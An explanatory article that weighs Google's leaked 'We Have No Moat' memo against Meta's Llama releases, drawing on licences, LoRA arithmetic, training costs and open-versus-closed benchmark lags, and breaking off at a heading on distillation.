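# Did Meta's Llama releases prove Google's leaked "We Have No Moat" memo right?

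## What did the leaked Google memo say, and what did it predict?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document from the spring of 2023. Its author, a software engineer, warned colleagues that freely available language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing) would overtake those of Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The author named Meta, the owner of Facebook, as the winner. The document leaked within weeks and became known as the "no moat" memo. Meta later gave away a series of models named Llama, and some commentators took two of those releases, Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later, as proof that the memo had been right. Whether those commentators are correct depends on the memo's predictions, which were much more specific than its title.

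### How the memo came out

Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google. They reported that Sernau posted it on an internal system in early April and that Google employees shared it thousands of times over the following weeks. An anonymous person then posted it on a public Discord server, where the consulting firm SemiAnalysis found it. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after verifying its authenticity and removing links to internal Google pages. In a preface, they cautioned that it was one employee's opinion, not the company's. They also disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked.

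Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, also dates the memo to early April, but the timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April. Sernau may have added to the document after first posting it, or the reporters' date may be approximate. Either way, the leaked version dates from mid-April or later.

Google did not comment to Love and colleagues on the memo's content. In July 2023 Nilay Patel, in *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, asked Demis Hassabis, the head of the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, about the memo. Hassabis thought it was real. He had not read it in detail, but he disagreed with its conclusions and described such documents as "just opinions". Roth, in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real*, highlighted his main reason, which was that Google and DeepMind had produced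 many of the field's breakthroughs and he would bet on them to produce the next ones. He also worried that people with bad intentions could adapt an open system that they lacked the skill to build. His bet on future breakthroughs does not quite answer Sernau, who accepted that Google invents things but argued that it could not keep its inventions to itself.

The word "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who compares a successful business to a castle. A moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. As Daniel explains, it may come from size that lowers costs, patents, a high cost of entry for newcomers, or a well-known brand. Sernau wrote mainly about technology and the cost of entry, and little about the possibility that a company can lose its technical lead and keep its customers. Hazy Research (2023), a group at Stanford University,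 noticed this gap the day after publication. It agreed that big companies' technical advantages were eroding but argued that their business and resource advantages would remain. Its writer, for example, used ChatGPT regularly but knew few people who had moved their searches to Bing, the Microsoft search engine that had adopted OpenAI's technology.

### LLaMA leaks, and volunteers improve it

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the more expensive, produces a general model from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions rather than continue a passage. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned for conversation. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023) described it as an aid to researchers who lack large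 computing infrastructure. Researchers had to apply for access, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

Someone posted the model on the message board 4chan on 3 March for anyone to download, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not say whether the leak was authentic, though one of its AI managers conceded that some people had tried to get round the approval process. Two US senators later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain that the vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. So the burst of activity that Sernau described did not result from a decision by Meta to give its model to everyone. Meta did make that decision with the later Llama releases, which makes them a different kind of event from the one he was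 explaining.

After the leak, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. A closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, stays on its maker's computers, and people can use it only through the maker's service. Sernau used "open source" for the whole open side, including LLaMA, which is looser than the established meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires developers to publish the parameters, the complete code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also let people use the system for any purpose. LLaMA's licence alone disqualified it. Later versions fail too, and the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa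 license is still not Open Source* objects that Meta's terms exclude some users and some uses.

The pace of the six weeks after LLaMA leaked impressed Sernau. On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that follows instructions. As Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Alpaca*, the group had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions with answers, for under $500, and then trained LLaMA on these for three hours on eight graphics processors, for under $100. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that pretraining the same small model took 82,432 processor-hours on the same type of chip, about 3,400 times the 24 used for Alpaca, and that pretraining the largest LLaMA took just over a million.

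The saving is real, but it goes to developers who build on models that others have paid for. Alpaca needed a pretrained model from Meta and answers from an OpenAI model. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Sernau knew that the volunteers depended on LLaMA, but he saw this as less of a problem than later critics might, because by his account others had already begun to pretrain open models from scratch.

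Sernau's timeline has a new development every few days. Someone got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, though too slowly to be practical, and six days later someone else ran it at a usable speed on a MacBook. Then came a series of chatbots, whose training costs he put at $300 for Vicuna and $100 each for GPT4All and Koala. For Vicuna he relied on a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes in *Leaked Google document*. It shows how GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, graded the answers of five others. The chart put ChatGPT at 100%, Google's chatbot Bard at 93%, Vicuna at 92%, Alpaca at 76% and the raw LLaMA at 68%. Sernau's labels on the chart place Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. The second interval looks too short, since the Vicuna announcement he links to is dated 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca. He himself called the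 evaluation method "suspect". The memo also uses GPT-4 only to grade other models, so the gap Sernau saw closing was with ChatGPT and Bard, not with the best closed model of the day.

### Why small changes were supposed to add up

Sernau also had to show that improvements could accumulate, because cheap imitation alone would leave the imitator behind. For this he relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021).

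Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Hu and colleagues instead freeze the original matrix W and train only a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can permanently add BA into W without slowing the model, or store B and A in a small separate file.

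The smallest LLaMA is 4,096 numbers wide, so a typical matrix in it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

- The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries.
- At rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries and A has as many again, 65,536 in all.
- The correction is therefore 256 times smaller than the matrix it corrects.

At rank 1 the factor would be 2,048, and it grows with the model's width, so Sernau's figure of "up to several thousand" is fair. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3, a much wider OpenAI model, by a factor of 10,000, partly by leaving most of the matrices unchanged. They also found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

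LoRA mainly saves memory. In the GPT-3 experiments, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, while training ran only about 25% faster. For hobbyists, the memory savings mattered most. Sernau thought the most important thing about Alpaca was Eric Wang's LoRA version, which anyone could train within hours on one consumer graphics card.

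A rank-8 correction is a narrow one, however. Every row of a rank-8 matrix is a mixture of the same eight rows, so the correction can push the model in only eight independent directions. Sernau's answer was that such updates are "stackable". One contributor adds instruction-following, another adds dialogue, others add reasoning or the use of tools, and the sum need not be low-rank even though each part is. The algebra bears him out. For any two matrices X and Y,

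rank(X + Y) ≤ rank(X) + rank(Y)

Each rank-8 update thus adds at most 8 to the rank of the total change, so a change of full rank, 4,096, takes at least 4,096 ÷ 8 = 512 updates. Contributors would then have trained 512 × 65,536 numbers, about 33.6 million, which is twice as many as the matrix contains. Stacking spreads the work over many people with modest machines without reducing the total.

A full-rank change is not necessarily a good one, either. The nearest test of the idea came two months after the leak, when *ReLoRA* (2023) pretrained models by repeatedly training a low-rank update, merging it into the model and starting another. This performed comparably to ordinary training, but a model starting from scratch first needed a short period of full-rank training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) still lists the method among the ways to build a high-rank change out of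 low-rank pieces, so Sernau's mathematical point still holds. But he imagined strangers adding separate skills from separate small datasets, whereas in *ReLoRA* one team trained towards one goal, with each update starting where the last had stopped. Neither the algebra nor *ReLoRA* shows that the strangers' additions would match what a new pretraining run can teach a model.

### From cheap updates to lost customers

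Sernau nevertheless argued that giant models were slowing Google down and that it should take models of under 20 billion parameters more seriously. He reasoned that a company that trains a giant model from scratch throws away the old pretraining and every improvement people have made on top of it, whereas the volunteers keep theirs. If an update costs about $100 and takes less than a day, the accumulated gains soon outweigh a small model's initial disadvantage in size. He also cited the precedent of image generation, where the open model Stable Diffusion, also with the help of LoRA, had attracted many contributors and products and, in his view, had made OpenAI's closed DALL-E increasingly irrelevant.

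The memo's commercial conclusions rest on this technical one. If free models are about as good and come without restrictions, customers have no reason to pay for Google's. Secrecy would not help, because researchers regularly take what they know to competitors, and because outsiders could now afford to do leading research of their own. Sernau wanted Google to publish the parameters of some small models and lead the open community, much as it had done with its Chrome browser and Android phone system. Meta was already in that position by accident. Volunteers were building on LLaMA's design, so Meta could put their improvements straight into its own products. This fits poorly with his remark that the community no longer depended on LLaMA, thanks to models the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch in March. If volunteers can switch to another company's design, Meta can lose the benefit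 of their unpaid work.

He hedged more than his title suggests. Google's models still held "a slight edge" in quality, he granted, and so did ChatGPT when human judges compared it with Koala. Whether language models would go the way of image generators "remains to be seen". His forecast about OpenAI has a condition attached, that the company does not change its stance on openness, and no date. Elsewhere the caution disappears, as when he called the best open models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Taken together, the memo comes to five predictions, the last of them partly a recommendation:

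1. Open source closes the quality gap and "will eventually eclipse" OpenAI, unless OpenAI changes its stance.
2. It does so by cheap, repeated fine-tuning of small models, which beats the slow retraining of giant ones.
3. People will not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one is comparable in quality.
4. Meta is the "one clear winner", because outsiders improve its architecture for nothing.
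5. Secrecy cannot hold, so Google should publish small models and work with the open-source community.

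## Who took Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as proof, and on what grounds?

Few people stated in print that Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had proved Sernau right; more often, commentators implied it. Those who said most clearly that he was right did so in early 2025, and they credited the Chinese company DeepSeek, not Meta. Some who wrote about the Llama releases mentioned the memo without endorsing it, and others made arguments similar to Sernau's without relying on him.

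### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, about eleven weeks after the memo became public. It came in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and companies could use it in their products free of charge. This removed an obstacle, because Vicuna and the other chatbots that volunteers had built on the first LLaMA had inherited its ban on commercial use. In Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast recorded just after the release, Simon Willison called the change "monumental".

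However, Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, pointed out two conditions in the licence. Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a language model outside the Llama 2 family. The first condition covered Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2 Under an ‘Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals’ License* (2023) adds Snap and Telegram, and notes that Twitter was small enough to use the model without permission. Since only the user count for June 2023 mattered, a start-up that reached that size later would not need permission.

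The second condition fits the memo less well. Sernau imagined projects freely building on one another's improvements. Meta's terms let developers build on Llama 2 and its offshoots, but did not let them use Llama 2 to improve a competing open model.

Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source* reports that the Open Source Initiative objected to the "open source" label that same month. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the argument was still going in late 2024, when Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared the objectors to people who think vinyl is the only true kind of good music and said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet their definition. Sernau's third prediction concerns free and *unrestricted* alternatives.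 Llama 2 did not meet that description for the largest technology companies, although the restrictions made little practical difference for most businesses.

Meta shared the model more generously than before but disclosed less about its training data. It had described the first LLaMA's data in enough detail for the RedPajama project to rebuild it. Willison wondered whether a copyright lawsuit over the first model explained the change.

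### What commentators said in July 2023

The show notes of the *Llama 2* podcast present it as a follow-up to an emergency episode from May, which Willison's *No Moat* explains was about the leaked memo. They rate Llama 2 as equal to OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but "nowhere near" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. The newsletter No Longer a Nincompoop was much bolder. A day after the release, its writer declared that open source had always been the future and that many companies, and even proprietary software, were in serious trouble.

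Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made a more careful version of this argument in his newsletter Interconnects. He called Llama 2 a "huge blow to the closed-source providers" because most companies could adapt it more freely and run it at much lower cost. It was also the first open model he was convinced had reached ChatGPT's level, except in coding.

His account of how Meta got there is less helpful to Sernau. Meta paid people to compare pairs of answers and trained two models to predict their preferences, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then tuned Llama 2 over five rounds to produce answers that these models scored highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert estimated that the comparisons alone would have cost about $25 million at market rates, and he considered a budget of this size the minimum for a general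 model. He thought one to three people could make a good instruction-following model, but that this kind of work needed a team of at least six to ten and contracts with outside firms.

Meta had also got better results when it left out millions of ready-made training examples from other sources and used 27,540 that it had commissioned. Meta agreed with Sernau that small, well-chosen datasets beat large ones. But he had expected the community to supply such data cheaply, and Meta found that much of the existing material was not good enough.

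### Meta's own reasons

Nothing in the chronology suggests that Meta took the idea from Sernau. Zuckerberg discussed open models with investors on 26 April 2023, the date in GuruFocus' *Q1 2023 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), eight days before SemiAnalysis published the memo. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said that most companies training large language models had business models that led them to keep their work closed, whereas Meta could help create an "open ecosystem". If much of the industry standardised on the same open tools and improved them, he said, Meta's own products would stay at the leading edge. This argument is very close to Sernau's fourth prediction.

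The leak of the first LLaMA did influence Meta. According to Goldman, developers wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives to ask for an open release, and some argued that the model could create an entire industry. The executives began to hold weekly calls about it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who led its research laboratory, were in favour because they expected outsiders to make the model better, faster and at lower cost. Others asked how Meta could ever charge for something that customers were used to getting free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for hacking. They could also point to Galactica, an open model trained on scientific texts, which Meta had withdrawn in November 2022 after three days of criticism for its false and offensive answers. Zuckerberg listened to all sides and then, as LeCun recalls, said "we're just going to do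 it".

Sernau and Zuckerberg were therefore both reacting to the enthusiasm for the leaked model. Llama 2 was more a second response to the events that prompted the memo than a later test of its claims.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, discussed the memo and the earnings call together in Stratechery's *Meta Open Sources Another AI Model* in May 2023. He found Sernau's point about fast, cumulative improvement compelling but thought Sernau had probably overstated his case. Thompson's main objection was that whether a company has a moat depends on what it sells. People know broadly how Google's search engine works, yet Google keeps its position through small differences in quality, default placement on most devices, user data and its advertising business. ChatGPT might similarly keep its customers after others matched its abilities.

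Meta, by contrast, does not sell access to models. It runs services full of material that its users create, so it benefits from cheaper tools for creating that material, whoever makes them. Thompson concluded that Meta needs the world to have many models but does not need to own the best one. Economists would call AI models a complement to Meta's business, a product that makes another more valuable, and a company benefits when its complements become cheap. It is less clear which part of Meta's business gains. Rickard, in *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, suggested that Meta could gain through features for Facebook and Instagram, specialised hardware, its programming framework PyTorch, a future paid service and marketing. More than a year later, Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, still told Goldman that Meta's openness was "the big puzzle" and hard to justify on purely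 economic grounds.

Thompson also doubted that volunteers could afford human feedback on the scale that had made ChatGPT pleasant to use, but he thought Meta could. Two months later, Meta paid for it. Llama 2 therefore supports his correction of the memo, that a rich company has to pay for the expensive parts, at least as well as it supports the memo itself.

### Zuckerberg's essay

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models. Zuckerberg published an essay with it, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which doesn't mention the memo.

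Zuckerberg began with Linux, the free operating system. Large technology companies had once invested heavily in their own closed versions of Unix, an older system, and few people expected an open one to win. Linux first attracted developers because it was cheap and they could modify it, and it later became more advanced and more secure than its closed competitors. He expected AI to develop in the same way. Hazy Research had already written of a "Linux moment in AI" the day after the memo came out. The comparison is weak in one respect, because many companies and individuals write Linux and it would survive the departure of any one of them, whereas each new Llama needs Meta to pay for the pretraining.

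He acknowledged that releasing Llama openly served Meta's interests. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He argued that Meta would give up little advantage by giving away one model, since competitors would soon have models about as good. He also argued that it would not hurt Meta's revenue, because Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models. He predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, and that most developers would begin to use mainly open source.

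| Sernau in 2023 | Zuckerberg in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open source will overtake OpenAI | Agrees, and expects Llama to lead from 2025 |
| Cheap updates to small models beat retraining giant ones | Offers a new giant model, which developers can use to fine-tune and distil smaller ones |
| People will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is as good | Expects most developers to switch, partly because running Llama costs about half as much as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model; makes no forecast about consumers |
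| Meta wins because outsiders improve its design for nothing | Agrees that outside work helps Meta, but puts more weight on independence from competitors |
| Secrecy cannot hold, so Google should publish small models | Agrees that secrecy is weak, because foreign states can steal models; gives Google no advice |

Sernau and Zuckerberg agree most on the idea behind the memo's title. Zuckerberg's remark that a single model gives no great advantage for long nearly restates "we have no moat". Their main difference is over method, because Sernau wanted Google to stop putting giant models first, while Zuckerberg presented one of the largest open models yet as the starting point for everyone else's small ones.

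The journalist Casey Newton made an argument even closer to Sernau's on the day of the release, also without mentioning the memo. In Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that products from the major AI developers had become mostly indistinguishable in his own tests. He considered this bad news for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which each charged $20 a month, and good news for Meta, which could undercut them without harming its advertising business. Newton inferred the threat to subscriptions from the products' similar quality and gave no figures for lost customers. He also found the closed models similar to one another, and if they are, competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could push prices down even if Meta gave nothing away.

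Newton also reported that 25 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, would offer Llama 3.1 on their computing platforms. Few organisations have the hardware to run the largest version, so many would rent access from companies that do. Google can therefore earn revenue from a free model that competes with its own.

### The credit goes to DeepSeek

Jackie Snow gave the memo its most explicit endorsement at the end of January 2025, writing in Quartz that DeepSeek "would prove Google prophetic". DeepSeek had just published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, which Snow judged a match for OpenAI's specialised reasoning systems. A month earlier, the company had said training another model, V3, cost $5.6 million, less than 6% of what GPT-4 had cost. After R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Snow took all this as a sign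 that there might be no moats in AI.

Snow overstates what the memo claimed. In Snow's summary, open models were often better than closed ones, but Sernau wrote that Google's models still had a slight edge. DeepSeek's achievement also differs from the one Sernau described, because a single company trained V3 from scratch rather than building it from volunteers' updates.

Two weeks later, Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, borrowed the memo's title. Zemlin (2025) wrote in *We Have No Moat* that the outcome had been visible even in 2023 and that closed models' lead had since shrunk to 24 hours. His evidence was that Hugging Face had released an open version of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, one day after the original. He conceded that the copy was "not yet comparable". Deep Research is also a set of instructions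 and tools around a language model, and these are much easier to copy in a day than the model itself. Zemlin's other example is closer to Sernau's argument. Stanford researchers had turned an open model into a reasoning model with 1,000 examples and $30 of computing, though he noted that the underlying model had cost far more. Meta has a small part in his account, as the maker of the first Llama models and of one of the model series that DeepSeek improved by distillation.

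Later verdicts varied. Two years after the leak, Asia Times called the memo a "prophecy" that closed developers had defied "for a while". In January 2026, Siegler recalled in *DeepSought* the prediction that cheap open models would replace expensive closed ones after R1, and wrote that this "is not what happened".

### Why a release is weak evidence

Sernau's five predictions did not include Meta giving away a good model. He advised Google to give one away, and he thought Meta had already won by accident. The releases can therefore support him only indirectly, and their weight as evidence depends on how much more likely they were if he was right than if he was wrong.

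Meta had good reasons to release Llama whether or not open models were going to win. It wanted cheaper tools and independence from its competitors, and it had no sales of model access to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a release was 90% if open models were going to win and 75% if they were not. Someone who started with a 50% probability that Sernau was right should then raise it to 90 ÷ (90 + 75), or about 55%, so the release would be only slight evidence for his view.

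Some of Meta's motives weaken the evidence further. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. If that was Meta's aim, it released Llama 2 partly to make Sernau's third prediction come true, so the release alone doesn't show that the prediction was right. Llama 2 did give businesses a model of roughly ChatGPT's standard that they could legally use, and so an alternative to OpenAI.

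Meta could also reverse its decision. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg promised openness "generation after generation". A year later, he cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a reason for Meta to choose more carefully what it gives away (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Neither the original releases nor his change of mind shows whether the memo was right, because Meta can open or close its models without any change in how good open models are or in what customers will pay for.

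## Did open models catch up, and did they do it the way the memo described?

Open-weight models have come within a few months of closed ones on most broad measures. Sernau was right that the quality gap would shrink, but open source has not yet overtaken OpenAI, as he predicted it would, although it came close in October 2026. He was less accurate about how the gap would shrink. Companies closed most of it by paying for large pretraining runs of their own, whereas he expected volunteers to close it with cheap, repeated fine-tuning of small models.

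### Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant

The memo cites three comparisons with ChatGPT. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's level. In more than half the comparisons run by Koala's developers at the University of California, Berkeley, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. Human judges preferred ChatGPT to the model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, by only 51.7% to 48.3%. All three results measure judges' preferences, and a judge who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake a confident answer for a correct one.

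*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cites the leaked memo as an example of the belief it examines. Seven of its eight authors had worked on Koala. The team fine-tuned three base models, the largest of them LLaMA 13B, on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

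Tests with known right answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the models answered these percentages correctly:

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | Fine-tuned on 6,000 ChatGPT examples that resemble the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so general imitation widened the larger model's gap from 11 points to 16. It didn't improve coding or general knowledge either. The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT on a second attempt. As a judge, GPT-4 had much the same preferences as the crowd workers, which casts doubt on Vicuna's 92%.

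Narrow imitation worked much better, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap. This partly supports Sernau, whose idea of stacking separate skills depends on such training. But training for conversation made the models worse at facts, and stacked updates could interfere with one another in the same way. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data, and they advised open developers to focus on better base models. They tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters and used only simple fine-tuning, so their results apply more to the chatbots of spring 2023 than to distillation in general.

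### What it took to match GPT-4o

Meta's Llama 3.1, fourteen months later, had a much better base model. Meta's Llama team published these scores for its largest version in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
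| Coding (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

Llama beat GPT-4o on 9 of the 16 tests that Meta listed, ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Llama was still eight points behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hardest science questions.

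Meta pretrained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This agrees with Meta's own figure. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the run would have taken about 67 days without interruptions.

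In Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy*, Nathan Lambert estimated that Llama 3.1 405B cost more than $100 million, at least a million times as much as the $100 fine-tunes in Sernau's memo. The $100 covered only updating an existing model, but Sernau expected a series of such updates to beat retraining from scratch. Meta retrained from scratch, using almost 50 times as much computation as it had for the largest Llama 2. It kept the design nearly unchanged and attributed the improvement mainly to better data and larger scale, though Sernau had thought scale mattered much less.

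Lambert also explained why open developers can't simply pool their efforts on a language model as operating system developers do. An operating system has many separate parts, so one person can write a printer driver while another repairs the file system, and the maintainers can test and merge each change separately. Pretraining, by contrast, sets all of a language model's parameters together in one long run. Lambert concluded that a language model needs central development and slower release cycles. He thought the tools for modifying models were just as important to open-source AI, and volunteers can write those the way they write an operating system.

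### Four months behind, on average

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed ones. It compares them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or 7 points.

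Comparisons between individual models are less certain than these averages suggest. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's margin of error for each model spans more than ten points, and the two ranges mostly overlap.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different scale and reaches a similar figure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, started from data by the research organisation METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It fitted trends for open and closed models and found a lag of 4.4 months. In its fit, closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio of

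2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If their task length doubled every three months instead, the same lag of 4.4 months would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. So the difference in capability can grow even if the lag stays the same. Progress has sped up, as Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In Mozilla's trends, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, which is faster than for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and small changes in either trend would change that date a lot.

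The lag also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) noted that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach that score.

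Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It cautions that people who run private tests may use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and that poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. All these figures count from a closed model's release, by which time its maker has already had it for some time.

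### The leading open models are Chinese, and large

In November 2026, the twelve highest entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* came from nine companies, all Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first, ahead of models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 140 times the upper limit of 20 billion that Sernau suggested, although it uses only 104 billion for each token.

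Kimi K3.1 Pro also came closer than any other model to fulfilling Sernau's first prediction. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot introduced the model on 23 October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and ranked fourth overall, above GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model. At that point people could use it only through Moonshot's own service. The company released the parameters on 4 November.

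Its results vary widely by subject. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 51.7 on a test of long coding projects, against 46.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. On scientific work at the command line, it scored 38.1, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also scored it nine points below Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

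EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the model's score on the Intelligence Index at 46 or 47 by 4 December, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The fall probably reflects a change in the index, since Artificial Analysis regularly replaces its tests with harder ones. The gap between the best open and closed models on this index was six points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and three in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). These numbers don't form a trend because the tests changed, but they do suggest that open models look best on older tests. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, practically tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but scored 13% on version 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on version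 4.0 three months after Kimi K3 came out, so open developers can also catch up quickly on a new test.

DeepSeek set this pattern with R1 in January 2025. R1 learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems that have checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag between OpenAI's o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months, based on several benchmark scores that both models reached.

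The Chinese companies also used much less computation than Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a sixth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B and about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which scored only 1.8 points higher on Epoch's index. Sernau's suspicion that the giant models of 2023 were wasteful therefore looks reasonable. But training Kimi K2.5 still took at least 200,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning Alpaca, even if Alpaca's eight processors ran at top speed for the full three hours.

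### How much comes from distillation?

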